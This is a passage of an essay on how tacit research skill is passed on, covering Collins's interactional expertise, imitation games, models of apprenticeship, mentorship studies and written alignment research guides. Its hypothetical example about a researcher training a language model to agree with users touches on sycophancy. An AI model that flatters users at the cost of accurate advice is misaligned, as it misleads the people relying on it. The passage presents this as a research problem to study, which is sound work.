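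The other two names fit badly. Collins's somatic knowledge depends on human bodies and brains, whereas Li and colleagues apply the word to choices such as the dimensions of an array or the schedule of a training run. A programmer learns these by trial and error, as a cyclist learns to balance, but can then write them down. Li and colleagues use "collective" for common practices that their system recorded in a knowledge base. The entries were simple engineering rules in the first round of practice, and by the third they included advice about designing methods. Other language models also improved when given the knowledge base. So the system had codified these practices, at least in a form that other models could use, whereas Collins says nobody can foresee how to codify collective knowledge.

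A more serious problem is that the definition counts a decision as tacit only if the agent can settle it from papers, code and trial runs. Anything an agent could learn only by working beside the authors falls outside $\mathcal R_3$, and so does not count as tacit knowledge. The study therefore cannot show how much close contact adds, only how far a learner might get without it. In these fields, that seems to be quite far. The system had no mentor to answer its questions, and it got much of what it needed from trial runs.

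Human learners may not do as well with the same resources. Claude Opus 4.5 had presumably read an enormous amount of public code before it saw these papers, and the system could repeat its experiments on 64 powerful processors. The fields were also convenient, with standard datasets and years of published programs. An alignment researcher who studies a new kind of misbehaviour in a large language model may find only two or three earlier papers, some of them without code.

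She also has no published score to aim at. PaperRepro could tell that its program was wrong because the original authors had reported a better result, much as the Glasgow physicists knew from Moscow that a higher Q was possible. Suppose she rewards a model for agreeing with users and finds that its advice gets only slightly worse. The effect may really be small, or a mistake in her code may have given half the training examples the wrong reward. Either way, the program finishes without an error message. She can learn from a guide to plant a known effect and check that her code detects it, or to read the examples one by one. But she has to suspect the result before she will spend a day checking it, and the logs may not show anything suspicious.

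## What does talking with researchers teach that reading their papers does not?

A colleague may help the researcher see that her result is doubtful. If he once gave half his training examples the wrong reward, he could tell her over lunch that an effect as small as hers made him suspicious. This is much less contact than an apprenticeship provides, since she doesn't watch him work and he doesn't correct her code. Collins has studied what such conversations can teach, partly by experimenting on himself.

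Collins first interviewed gravitational-wave physicists in 1972. From the mid-1990s he went to nearly all their conferences for about ten years and talked physics with them over coffee and dinner. In *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (2016), he says he did this quite well, although he could not do a calculation, contribute to a paper or help build the apparatus.

### The ladder of expertise

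In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), Collins and Robert Evans, his colleague at Cardiff University, set out the kinds of knowledge that a person can have of a specialist field. Four of them form a ladder:

- *Popular understanding* comes from news reports, documentaries and popular books.
- *Primary source knowledge* comes from reading the field's journal articles without joining in its social life.
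- *Interactional expertise* is the ability to talk competently about the field's work without being able to do it. People acquire it through long conversation with researchers.
- *Contributory expertise* is the ability to do the work. Those who have it can normally talk about the work too.

On this account, a person can reach the first two levels by reading on her own but needs other people to reach the third.

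An argument from 2000 illustrates the third rung. Barry Barish directed LIGO, the American project to detect gravitational waves with laser instruments whose arms are four kilometres long. He told Collins that a prototype with 40-metre arms had already reduced noise to about the level the big detectors needed, and that the longer arms would provide the remaining sensitivity. When Collins asked how the prototype had been set up, Barish confirmed that it had run without power recycling, which the big detectors would use to get more light into their arms. He agreed that adding it might create new noise, but called this "technical" noise, which would take hard work to remove but did not threaten the design.

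*Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) reprints the exchange with a note in which Collins challenges readers to work out his question before they read on. He says that those who can't have less interactional expertise than he has, even if his clear explanations have made them feel otherwise. Collins was drawing on the arguments of a LIGO scientist who disagreed with Barish, and he knew what was still in dispute because he had been talking to both sides.

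### A paper that nobody read

Collins and Evans argue that someone who knows a field only from its literature cannot tell which papers the insiders ignore. Their standard example is Joseph Weber, who built the first gravitational-wave detectors in the 1960s and claimed to have detected waves. Other physicists eventually agreed that he had made mistakes in his statistics and data handling. In 1996 he published a paper reporting that his old signals coincided with gamma-ray bursts, flashes of high-energy radiation from space. To an outsider, it looked like a possible Nobel Prize. When Collins asked physicists around the field about the paper, he found that he was the only person who had read it. They had ignored it because Weber had lost so much credibility, not because anyone had found an error in it.

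A reader who relied on the journals would have seen Weber's paper as a respectable article by a famous pioneer. The paper also passed the preprint server arXiv's automatic screening without difficulty when Collins, Ginsparg and Reyes-Galindo (2016) tested it and three others for *A note concerning Primary Source Knowledge*.

Physicists can quickly judge that a paper isn't worth studying. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, describe a survey in which Collins sent gravitational-wave physicists a radical critique of their detectors by a university physics professor. One remarked that the professor clearly knew how to write a scientific paper, but they all chose not to study the critique further. They had never heard of the author or the journal, the author had achieved little, and the journal's contributors mostly cited one another. The paper also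 struck them as a typical, outdated attack on relativity.

An outsider could check several of these points in an hour. But the same checks would have misled her about Weber, because his record was distinguished. She needed to know that his colleagues had stopped believing him, which any of them could have told her in one sentence. This knowledge is therefore relational in Collins's sense, and it stays out of print because people are reluctant to publish such remarks about colleagues. When Collins printed an exchange in which a physicist joked that a weird argument was less surprising considering who had made it, he replaced the name with a row of Xs, which made the remark useless to a learner.

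The insiders' judgement can also be wrong. None of the physicists had checked Weber's 1996 analysis, so their silence was evidence about his reputation and only indirectly about his data. A newcomer who learns from conversation what to ignore will also pick up the community's mistakes.

Thabo Mbeki, then president of South Africa, read some scientific papers on the toxicity of AZT, a drug that makes mothers less likely to pass HIV to their babies, and barred the public health service from using it for this purpose. In a 2007 paper (abstract in Cardiff University's *Publications*), Martin Weinel classifies Mbeki's expertise as primary source knowledge. He argues that it led Mbeki to present the claims of a few mavericks as a serious contribution to the debate, with tragic consequences for tens of thousands of babies. But the clinical evidence for AZT was also in print, so Mbeki might have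 avoided the mistake by reading more widely.

A recent experiment with chatbots also suggests that a bad selection of papers is the greater danger. Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, gave two versions of ChatGPT ten fringe physics papers each and told them to treat the papers as authoritative and not to compare them with mainstream work. Their answers were fluent, but physicists marked them at or near zero out of ten. The ordinary version, without these papers or instructions, scored between 6 and 10 on the same questions. It had not learned by talking with physicists either, but mainstream science dominates the text it learned from. The questions concerned fairly settled matters, so the experiment provides little evidence of how far wide reading would help at the research frontier.

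A good reading list already reflects an insider's judgement about what to read. Collins and Evans's argument therefore applies less to a student who follows the list than to one who reads beyond it or uses it some years after its last revision.

### Passing as a physicist

Collins tested his own interactional expertise with an imitation game, in which a judge puts written questions to two hidden people and tries to work out which one is pretending to be something he is not. A gravitational-wave physicist set seven technical questions, and Collins and another physicist in the field answered them by email. Nine other gravitational-wave physicists then read both sets of answers, knowing that one was by Collins. Seven said they could not tell them apart, and two picked Collins as the physicist.

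*Nature* reported the result in 2006. The conditions helped Collins a good deal. According to Collins and Evans, the rules banned mathematical questions. A request for a short calculation would have exposed him. They also report that nobody asked anything personal, such as who had supervised his doctorate, and that the organisers edited the answers to remove obvious signs of style.

Whether this rule was fair depends on whether mathematics belongs to the language of physics or to its practice. Collins has argued in a separate paper that physicists often follow one another's work without going through the mathematics. This may be true of people who build detectors, but in theoretical alignment research, where much of the discussion is about definitions and proofs, the same rule would exclude most of the questions a judge would want to ask.

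By 2015 Collins was going to about one meeting a year, and he set up a larger test to see how far his expertise had faded. One of the eight new questions asked how ten times more laser power would change a detector's sensitivity at different frequencies. Nine people answered: Collins, three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew Collins's work. The markers received all 72 answers in random order and gave each one to four points, so each person could score at most 32. The table shows average totals.

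| Who answered | Marked by 4 gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marked by 2 other social scientists | Marked by Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| 3 other physicists | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| 2 social scientists | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

The specialists marked Collins close to their colleagues and well above physicists who worked down the corridor. The social scientists who knew nothing of the field gave everyone about the same marks. Two physicists from another university also marked the answers. One hardly distinguished between the groups. The other gave the specialists 25 and Collins only 19. Collins finds this puzzling and thinks it may be due to style.

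These numbers are small, and the test lacks the comparison that would matter most for a curriculum, because nobody in it had read the gravitational-wave literature intensively without talking to the physicists. The astronomer who did best among the three other physicists said he had relied on seminars, papers he had seen on committees, and magazine articles. Collins had read a great deal and also talked with the physicists, and he told Physics Today that he had studied mathematics, physics and chemistry at school. His score shows that a person can become fluent in a field without doing its work, but it can't show how much of his fluency came from conversation.

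Collins's clearest mistake was about why a detector would be built underground. He marked the physicists down because he thought the main benefit was protection from changes in air density caused by wind. He had been right ten years earlier, but physicists had since decided that tiny ripples in the ground mattered more. Collins uses this to show how interactional expertise decays without constant contact. But he quotes published reviews from 2000 and 2011 to document the change, so he could have kept up on this point by reading the 2011 review.

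He had more trouble with the people. After the first detection in September 2015, he saved 104 emails from two days of discussion among the physicists. They came from 45 people, and he knew only about 20 of them. He thinks he would have known about 40 a few years earlier. He could fill a gap in his technical knowledge with a short conversation, but relearning whose opinions to take seriously would have taken years.

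### Fluency without practice

Collins and Evans have also run imitation games outside science. They began in 2004 with colour-blind people and people with perfect pitch, and later tested people who had been blind from a very early age. In one version, a sighted judge questions a sighted person and a blind person who pretends to see. In another, a blind judge questions a blind person and a sighted person who pretends to be blind. The blind people are much better at pretending than the sighted people are.

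Collins's explanation is that blind people spend their lives talking with sighted people, while few sighted people spend much time talking with blind people. This is plausible, and the comparison shows that pretending is not easy for everyone. But the judges also differ, and a blind judge who understands sighted people well may be better at thinking of questions that expose those pretending to be blind.

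Collins and Evans call their conjecture from such cases the *strong interactional hypothesis*: someone who has only talked with practitioners can in principle become as fluent as they are, so that no test using language alone could tell them apart. They admit that they did not really believe it in 2007. They chose blindness as a hard case in which to find its limit, and were surprised when none appeared. In other games, though, judges of both sexes have identified the person pretending to belong to their own sex more often than chance would explain, even though men and women talk to each other all the time.

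Collins and Evans acknowledge that the hypothesis is very hard to test. Someone who fails may not have talked with practitioners for long enough, and someone who passes may have learned partly in another way.

The philosophers Evan Selinger and Hubert Dreyfus doubt that anyone can become fluent without bodily experience. Their argument with Collins centres on Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks who was almost totally disabled from birth but spoke fluently. Selinger and Dreyfus reply that she still had a body with a front and a back, and could learn from that. Collins answers that if so little bodily experience is enough, people can learn nearly everything else about a practice from conversation. He accepts that a community needs people who can do the work, because otherwise its language would never develop, but he denies that every speaker has to be able to do it.

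Rodrigo Ribeiro's objection is closer to ordinary training. He studied three interpreters who had helped a Japanese steel company transfer its technology to a Brazilian one for more than thirty years. They had learned to talk about steel-making while near the work, and Ribeiro concluded that this proximity makes interactional expertise easier to acquire. In later research he found that people more deeply immersed in the practice understood it better. Collins and Evans reply that such people also hear more of the talk, so the finding hardly bears on their hypothesis. Their own evidence doesn't separate talk from proximity either, because Collins had spent years visiting laboratories. Which of them is right matters little to a student, since the easiest place to hear researchers talk is usually where they work.

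Other critics have found the concept too narrow or too vague. Kathryn Plaisance and Eric Kennedy want it to cover anyone who can "interact interestingly" with experts, a phrase from Collins and Evans's own 2002 definition. Collins and Evans answer that this would let in people who only believe they understand the science, such as parents who became convinced that the MMR vaccine causes autism. They propose several checks instead:

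- Could the person pass an imitation game, or at least an imagined one under ideal conditions?
- How long has she spent in conversation with the leading specialists?
- Can she tell credible publications from the rest without a formal explanation?

People who overestimate their understanding will presumably pass a game they only imagine playing, and time spent in a field measures opportunity better than ability. The question about publications is more useful because a teacher can set it. She could give a student ten papers on one topic, ask which ones active researchers rely on, and compare the student's answers with those of several researchers.

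### What a discussion group can add

A reading list in alignment research is meant to give a student primary source knowledge. A student who finishes it should be able to explain the main papers, but she may not know that researchers have quietly stopped trusting one of them. Regular discussion with active researchers is meant to build interactional expertise, and she will get more from it if she asks about things she could not have read, such as which well-known result they would not build on and what people in the field are arguing about this month.

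It matters who leads the discussion. Collins and Evans say that a teaching assistant has expertise in science as taught in classrooms, which differs from science at the frontier. A study group whose leader finished the same course last year will mostly discuss the field as the course presents it. Time also matters, since eight weekly meetings of an hour and a half come to twelve hours, while Collins and Evans speak of one or two years for an ordinary fieldworker. Such a course can introduce a student to the conversation among researchers, but she will have to find a way to keep taking part after it ends.

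For some jobs, interactional expertise may be most of what a person needs. Collins says peer reviewers and the managers of large scientific projects depend on it, because they have to judge work they could not do themselves. People who fund alignment research or write policy about it seem to be in a similar position.

A future researcher needs more than conversation, because, as Collins and Evans make clear, nobody can learn a practice just by talking about it. Fluency does, however, give a learner a framework and a direction when she starts to practise. Collins once used what he had learned to work out some principles of gravitational-wave data analysis. He ended up in a heated argument with the physicists, and later called the attempt futile and perhaps misguided.

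The 2015 test is also a warning for anyone who selects researchers by interview. Interviewers without specialist knowledge would have had little reason to prefer the physicists to the social scientists. Specialists would have ranked the candidates much better, but they would have given 25 points out of 32 to a man who could not do a calculation, a gap they would have found by asking him to do one.

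## How does working beside an expert pass on a skill, and how large is the effect?

Collins talked with physicists for decades and still could not do their calculations. Their students learn to do them, usually while working for someone who already can. How they learn is not obvious, because the expert can't state much of what she knows and the student can't see it. Stephen Turner thought that copying a hidden skill exactly from one person to another would take something close to magic. *The Cultural Transmission of Tacit Knowledge* (Miton and DeDeo, 2022) avoids this difficulty with a mathematical model in which the expert passes on only a small part of the skill and the learner works out the rest from the task.

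### How a few corrections can teach a whole skill

The model treats a skill as a long list of choices with two options each. When a horse makes a certain movement, for example, the rider can lower or raise her hands and relax or straighten her back. Some options suit each other and others clash, and Miton and DeDeo call these relationships constraints. Clashing choices make riding harder, though the rider may not know which choice is to blame. Usually no set of choices satisfies every constraint, so every style of riding is a compromise, and several quite different styles may work about equally well.

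A made-up example with six choices is small enough to work through by hand. Call the two options 0 and 1, and suppose that choices 1, 2 and 3 concern the rider's upper body and choices 4, 5 and 6 her legs. There are eight constraints:

- Choices 1 and 2 should match.
- Choices 1 and 3 should match.
- Choices 2 and 3 should match.
- Choices 4 and 5 should match.
- Choices 4 and 6 should match.
- Choices 5 and 6 should match.
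- Choices 3 and 4 should match.
- Choices 1 and 6 should differ.

Nobody can satisfy all eight constraints. If choice 1 matches 3, 3 matches 4 and 4 matches 6, then 1 also matches 6, which breaks the last constraint. A rider must therefore break at least one, and four patterns break only one: 111000, 111111, 000111 and 000000.

Suppose the local style is 111000. A beginner starts with random choices, changes one at a time and keeps any change that makes riding easier. She will always reach one of the four good patterns, but she has only a one in four chance of reaching the local one. Practice can't help her choose between them, because all four are equally comfortable.

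Now a teacher insists on option 1 for choice 2 and option 0 for choice 5, and leaves the other four choices alone. A beginner who starts with 011001 might proceed like this:

| What she does | Pattern | Broken constraints (pairs of choices) |
|---|---|---|
| Starts | 011001 | 1–2, 1–3, 3–4, 4–6, 5–6 |
| Changes choice 1 | 111001 | 1–6, 3–4, 4–6, 5–6 |
| Changes choice 6 | 111000 | 3–4 |

She would reach the same pattern from any other start, because with choices 2 and 5 fixed, 111000 is the only pattern she can't improve by changing one of the other four. But the teacher has to fix the right choices. If the teacher fixes choices 1 and 2, which both concern the upper body, some beginners will settle on 111111 instead.

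A rider who has settled on 111111 has three choices wrong and can't easily correct them one at a time. Correcting any one of them first means she breaks at least two constraints instead of one, which makes riding harder and gives her good reason to return to her old habit. But if the teacher holds her to the right option for choice 5, she can then make riding easier by changing choice 6 and then choice 4, which brings her to 111000.

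### The simulation

Miton and DeDeo simulated much larger skills, with learners who respond to the constraints imperfectly. Each choice $x_i$ is either $+1$ or $-1$, and the probability of a complete pattern $x$ depends on how well it fits the constraints ($C$) and the teacher's instructions ($F$):

$$P(x)\propto e^{\beta C+\tau F},\qquad C=\sum_{i,j}r_{ij}x_ix_j,\qquad F=\sum_{i\in T}t_ix_i$$

The number $r_{ij}$ is positive if choices $i$ and $j$ should match and negative if they should differ. The teacher fixes the choices in the set $T$, and $t_i$ is the option she insists on for choice $i$. The learner responds closely to the task when $\beta$ is large and obeys the teacher closely when $\tau$ is large. Patterns that satisfy more of the constraints and follow the teacher's instructions are therefore more likely.

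In the main simulation, the skill had thirty choices and the teacher fixed four. About 70% of learners copied all thirty correctly. For skills with between ten and a hundred choices, the teacher had to fix 10% to 15% of them for at least half of learners to copy the whole pattern.

Learners who failed often made many mistakes, and about as many got twenty choices wrong as got three wrong. Miton and DeDeo compared them with imaginary learners who could see all thirty choices and copied each one separately, with a one in six chance of error. Both kinds of learner averaged five mistakes. In the main simulation, 70% of learners made none, so the 30% who failed must have averaged about seventeen. The separate copiers had only a $(5/6)^{30}$ chance of a perfect copy, or about 0.4%, but most of them came fairly close.

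The model also suggests that a laboratory relying on this kind of teaching could lose a good practice. Miton and DeDeo had seven learners in each generation vote on which practice to teach the next. Occasionally a practice lasted for hundreds of generations, but most were much shorter-lived. When several learners happened to pick up the same bad habits, they could outvote the rest, and the group then usually taught a worse practice. The worse practice was also usually harder to pass on, so most changes were followed by another within a generation or two. The group could recover the original practice only by accident.

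### When the task does not correct the learner

The model depends most on the learner being able to sense whether a change has made things better. A rider can, but a student who has picked a poor research problem often can't, which corresponds to a very small $\beta$ in the model. Her teacher's four corrections would then fix only four choices, and the other twenty-six would stay random.

The model also favours the teacher by assuming that they know which four choices to fix. Miton and DeDeo found these by simulation. They tested every choice, kept the one that helped learners most, then looked for the best one to add to it, and so on. This required knowing the complete pattern, which a real teacher doesn't know, so a real teacher may insist on four habits that have little effect on the rest. The simulated learners also obeyed almost perfectly.

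This study was a computer simulation with no human learners. It shows that teaching of this kind could work, and it makes a prediction that teachers could check. If learners are picking up a tacit skill in this way, most will do extremely well, a few equally able ones will do extremely badly, and there will be few near misses. The model also supports Turner's view of training, in which two people can develop identical habits without most of the skill passing between them, provided that the task pushes them both the same way.

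### Making an expert's thinking visible

When a task does little to correct a learner's mistakes, an expert has to correct them. In 1989, the education researcher Allan Collins (not Harry Collins) proposed a way to do this with Brown and Newman, which they called cognitive apprenticeship. A tailor's apprentice can watch the tailor cut cloth, but a student watching a researcher interpret a graph can't see the reasoning, so the researcher has to explain it.

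Maher, Gilmore and colleagues (2013), in *Cognitive Apprenticeship and the Supervision of Science and Engineering Research Assistants*, summarise the method from a 1991 article by Collins, Brown and Holum. The expert first does the task while explaining her thinking (modelling). Then she watches students try it and comments (coaching), and gives them enough help to take on harder parts (scaffolding). As the work gets more difficult, she asks students to explain and reflect on their own thinking. Eventually the students look for new problems to solve.

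Suppose a student trains a language model to agree with users, and its advice gets only slightly worse. The supervisor might say that the effect looks suspiciously small and that she would check the rewards first, then open the data and do so. The next time a result looks odd, the supervisor asks the student what to check first and critiques the answer. After several such results, the student chooses the checks herself and has to defend them.

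An expert who works like this gradually puts some of her tacit knowledge into words. She may be able to say why she distrusts a particular result even if she has no general rule for when to distrust one. Her explanation could be wrong, as the laser builders' belief about accurate machining was. Coaching carries less of this risk because she only has to tell good work from bad, and she can do that without knowing how she does it.

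### Eight doctoral students

Maher and colleagues studied whether supervisors teach this way by following eight first-year doctoral students in science and engineering, all research assistants at one American university. Each student wrote a research proposal in the autumn and revised it by the spring. At least two raters scored both versions on ten skills, such as framing a testable hypothesis and recognising a study's limitations. The team also interviewed the students and their supervisors.

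With one exception, the pairs met regularly to discuss research, which made much of their thinking visible. The researchers found less evidence of apprenticeship, meaning a planned series of increasingly hard tasks with feedback on each. Students mostly did whatever the supervisor's current project needed. Six of the eight students worked in teams, but only two of those six seemed to have much positive involvement with their teammates.

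Neither the amount of contact nor the warmth of the relationship was a good guide to progress. Lin (a pseudonym), a chemistry student, saw her supervisor every day but improved noticeably in only one area. She was having trouble with her experiments, partly because other students had given her a virus at the wrong concentration, and her supervisor doesn't seem to have discussed this with her. Alex had worked with his supervisor for three years and called their relationship great, but his score did not rise on any of the ten skills. He said his most useful experience was being scolded in public for doing one part of his project completely wrong. Maher and colleagues ask why nobody had told him sooner.

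Li, a biologist, made large gains on nearly every skill. His supervisor went through the whole project with him, broke it into pieces for the coming weeks and gave him time to think. Kate had little experience with large databases and her supervisor was short of money, but they met two or three times a week to write papers and grant proposals. She rose from novice to intermediate level on most skills. In general, the students who improved more were more likely to describe detailed planning or joint writing with a supervisor.

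With only eight students, the study is more useful for suggesting ideas than for measuring an effect. Supervisors may also write papers with the students who are already improving fastest. The raters knew which proposals came from the spring, and students who started with low scores had more room to improve. John had the highest total in the autumn and made progress on only two skills, but he had also fallen out with his supervisor, who moved him to a master's degree. The study does show that a student can have a supervisor without receiving cognitive apprenticeship, so comparing students with and without a mentor may be a poor test of the method.

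### Supervisors, postdocs and senior students

David Feldon, who worked on the study of the eight students, later led a much larger one with Litson and other colleagues. They followed 336 students who had started doctorates in biology at 53 American universities in 2014, and published the results in 2019 as *Postdocs’ Lab Engagement Predicts Trajectories of Ph.D. Students’ Skill Development*. Every year for four years, the students submitted a piece of research writing that nobody else had edited. Two raters, who did not know whose work it was, scored it on twelve skills. In their second year, once they had joined a permanent laboratory, the students reported which lab members took part in each of ten activities, such as designing experiments and discussing current ideas in the field.

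About 35% of students improved steadily over the four years. Just over half stayed level or declined slightly, which suggests that time in a laboratory does not reliably improve these skills. Feldon and colleagues then looked for features of the laboratories that predicted steady improvement. Students were more likely to improve steadily where postdocs, researchers who have recently finished doctorates, joined in laboratory discussions (odds ratio 4.2, 95% confidence interval 1.6 to 11.1). Nothing that supervisors did predicted improvement, nor did the students' reports of how often and how well they interacted with faculty.

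The figure of 4.2 is a ratio of odds, not probabilities, although Feldon and colleagues describe the students as 4.2 times as likely to improve. If 20% of students in laboratories with silent postdocs improve steadily, their odds are 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.2 gives odds of 1.05, or a probability of about 51%. The students would then be about two and a half times as likely to improve, which is still a large effect if it is real.

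Students were also more likely to move into a higher-scoring group between the third and fourth years when postdocs or senior students took part in discussions, with odds ratios of 5.1 and 4.5 respectively. These figures are less reliable because only 7% of students, or roughly twenty people, made such a move. More than half of the scores were missing by the fourth year. The team also tested 78 predictors for each outcome, which makes chance findings more likely, although it adjusted the results for the number of tests.

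The study is decent evidence that postdocs and senior students help, but weak evidence that supervisors don't. Presumably nearly every student reports that the head of the laboratory takes part in its discussions. If so, the survey can't show whether the supervisor's participation matters, because it has too few laboratories without it for comparison. The students also reported who did each activity, but not how well they did it.

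Selection could explain some of the effect of postdocs. Better students may choose lively laboratories, and a supervisor who gets everyone talking may be a good teacher in other ways. Richer laboratories can afford more postdocs, but money alone is unlikely to explain the effect, because postdocs' participation predicted improvement while merely having them in the laboratory did not. Of 82 students interviewed, 18 described hands-on instruction from postdocs and 17 described feedback on their work, which might be how postdocs help. A postdoc may also remember more clearly than a professor what she did not understand as a student, which would make mismatched salience less of a problem.

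The scores don't show the pattern that Miton and DeDeo's model predicts, in which most learners do extremely well. Depending on the year, between 9% and 21% of students were in the high-scoring group and between 38% and 63% were in the low-scoring one. This is only an indirect test, because the raters judged how well students wrote about research, not how closely their habits matched their mentors', and could not observe their skill at the bench.

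### The students of future prizewinners

A student's first four years may be too short to show what a mentor has taught her. Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020) looked at whole careers in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, linking records of 37,157 mentors and students in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics to the 1.17 million papers these people published between 1960 and 2017.

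Outstanding scientists attract outstanding students, so a simple comparison would give mentors credit for talent they only recruited. To address this, Ma and colleagues matched mentors who would later win a scientific prize with others in the same field who had nearly the same record up to the year of the prize, including publications, citations, number of students and university rank. They reasoned that two such mentors should attract equally good students. They then compared the careers of students who had graduated before the prize.

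| What the student achieved | How many times as likely, before adjustment | After adjustment for other differences |
|---|---|---|
| Won a scientific prize | 5.2 | 2.1 |
| Joined the US National Academy of Sciences | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| Did both and was among the most cited quarter of the field | 5.4 | 1.5 |

The adjusted figures are much smaller, and the lower two are only just distinguishable from no effect. But they may not be closer to the truth. Ma and colleagues adjusted for how often other scientists cited the student and how many co-authors she had, and a good mentor might have improved both. If so, the adjustment removed part of the effect they were trying to measure.

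The matching may also have missed some selection, because it used only what databases record. Students also hear from other researchers which scientists are doing exciting work, much as gravitational-wave physicists knew whose papers to ignore. The best students could have used this knowledge to find future prizewinners years before they won.

Some evidence counts against the idea that gifted students simply picked the right mentor. Such students should have been ahead from the start, unless they also tended to take on slow, difficult problems. But the two groups of students got first jobs at universities of similar rank, and for about ten years the future prizewinners' students were behind, with 28 citations a year against 37, before they overtook the others. A prizewinning mentor might also help former students win prizes by nominating them. The ratios were much the same for students who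 had graduated at least ten years before the mentor's prize, but this does not rule out an effect of nominations, since the mentor could still nominate them afterwards.

Students did best when they worked on different topics from their mentor and wrote only a small share of their papers with the mentor. Ma and colleagues suggest that these students had learned something general, such as how to select a problem or present a result, which might be called tacit knowledge, but the study did not measure it. Kellogg Insight, a magazine from Northwestern University's business school, reports that Uzzi worried about remote work during the COVID-19 pandemic because he believed tacit knowledge passes best face to face. He may be right, but the study did not record how mentors and students met.

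Mentors may matter more later in training. Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018), in *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, analysed 18,856 researchers, mainly in neuroscience and other biomedical fields, and found that the researchers' success had more to do with their postdoctoral supervisors than with their doctoral supervisors. Postdocs are the learners here, not the teachers as in Feldon's study. Selection is probably a greater problem in this comparison, because applicants for postdoctoral jobs already have publication records, which the best laboratories can use to choose among them.

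### Mathematics students after the dismissals of 1933

Removing selection altogether would require assigning students to mentors at random, which few students would accept. *Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) instead used a historical event that changed students' teachers for reasons unrelated to the students' ability. In April 1933 the new Nazi government passed a law to expel Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which included most German professors. By the end of 1934, German universities had lost 41 of their 224 mathematics professors. Göttingen lost 10 of 17 and Berlin 5 of 13, but many departments lost nobody. Most of those dismissed left the country quickly and could hardly keep supervising students.

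Waldinger collected data on all 690 people in his sources who obtained a doctorate in mathematics from a German university between 1923 and 1938. He rated each professor by the citations to articles the professor had published from 1925 to 1932. A professor with two articles from those eight years, one cited ten times and the other six, had a rating of $(10+6)/8=2$. A department's quality was the average rating of its professors, so it changed only when people joined or left.

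He then compared the change in students' results at departments damaged by the dismissals with the change at other departments over the same years. He measured each department against its own past, so the fact that Göttingen's students had always done well could not distort the comparison. National events such as the Depression affected all departments and largely cancelled out. The table shows his estimates of the effect of a one-standard-deviation improvement in faculty quality.

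| Outcome | Average for all students | Change with better faculty |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | +13 percentage points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | +10 percentage points |
| Had any lifetime citations | 30% | +16 percentage points |
| Number of lifetime citations | 11.2 | +6.3 |

These effects are large, about half the average or more in every row. Selection explains much less here than in the other studies, though it may explain some. Students often changed universities, and those who finished in the later 1930s had time to avoid a weakened department. Persecution drove out many Jewish students as well as professors, but Waldinger reports that excluding all Jewish students from the analysis did not change the results.

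The study measures the quality of a department, not whether a student lost his own supervisor. Aachen lost three of its seven mathematicians, but its average rating rose because the three had been cited less than the colleagues who stayed. A student there who had lost his supervisor would count as having gained a better faculty. Waldinger included the number of students per professor as a separate factor, but neither measure shows which students had been working with which professors.

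The dismissed professors' articles stayed in the journals, so students at Göttingen lost the people but kept much of what they had written. Those articles evidently did not make up for the loss. But besides passing on skill, the professors had written recommendations, known editors and suggested problems that other mathematicians cared about. Political suspicion of a department may also have hurt its graduates, though probably more in their chances of a professorship than in citations to their work. Waldinger's figures are therefore the best estimate here of how much good teachers help a research student, and an upper limit on how much of that help comes from tacit knowledge.

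*Peer Effects in Science*, a companion study of the same dismissals, found that the professors who stayed did not become less productive when their departments got worse, but they did when they lost good co-authors, even at other universities. The study's explanation is that young researchers depend on the people around them because they do not yet have a professional network outside their university. A newcomer to alignment research is usually in the same position as those students, and will probably gain more from good colleagues nearby in her first few years than later, when she has contacts elsewhere.

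## Which parts of alignment research skill have been written down?

A newcomer with no good colleagues nearby can still turn to written guides. Neel Nanda, who leads a team in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, has written the fullest set. His 2025 sequence *How I Think About My Research Process* has four posts, including *My Research Process*, on habits of mind, and *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*. *How to win a best paper award* (Carlini, 2026) covers similar topics from the point of view of a security researcher who works on machine learning.

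Several earlier guides are still in use. Richard Ngo's *AGI safety career advice* (2023) gives beginners an overview of the field. In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, Ethan Perez lists the qualities his strong collaborators tend to share and roughly how much each one matters. LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers post, has an index page called *Research Taste* that links to Perez's tips and to older posts on method, such as Paul Christiano's *My research methodology*. Learners can also practise with exercise notebooks from ARENA, a training course in London. *New ARENA material* (2026) announced eight more sets.

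Together, these sources cover eight parts of the skill. For each part, the table lists one usable instruction and what a reader must already be able to judge to follow it.

| Part of the skill | Written source | Instruction | What the reader has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background concepts and threat models | *AGI safety career advice* | Look for the core intuition for why a research direction will succeed | Whether the intuition is sound |
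| Engineering | *New ARENA material* | Rebuild a published result and compare your numbers | Very little, because the exercise supplies the answer |
| Running and debugging experiments | *My Research Process* | Test the code on a small model first | Whether a failure there matters for the large model |
| Reading model behaviour | *My Research Process* | Study randomly chosen examples | What counts as an example of the behaviour |
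| Distrusting one's own results | *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* | Assume you have made a mistake and ask what it is | Which mistakes are likely |
| Choosing problems | Carlini | Write the best conclusion you could hope for before you start | Whether anyone would care about it |
| Knowing when to stop | Carlini | Start with the sub-problem most likely to fail | Which one that is |
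| Writing up | *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* | Reduce the project to one to three claims | Which results matter to readers |

Background concepts look like the easiest part to learn from reading. One such concept is the threat model, an account of how AI systems could cause serious harm, and Ngo names the reports he most often recommends on it. He also names lines of research that he thinks newcomers overrate, and links to critiques of them. The physicists Collins studied knew which papers to ignore but seldom said so in print, so Ngo's warnings are unusually useful to an outsider.

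But such advice goes out of date quickly. In 2023 Ngo sent beginners to Nanda's list of 200 open problems in mechanistic interpretability. Nanda explains in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that by late 2025 his team had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and turned to problems it could test on current models. A student who worked through Ngo's recommendations in 2026 might have spent months on a kind of problem that Nanda's own team had abandoned.

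### Exercise notebooks and software libraries

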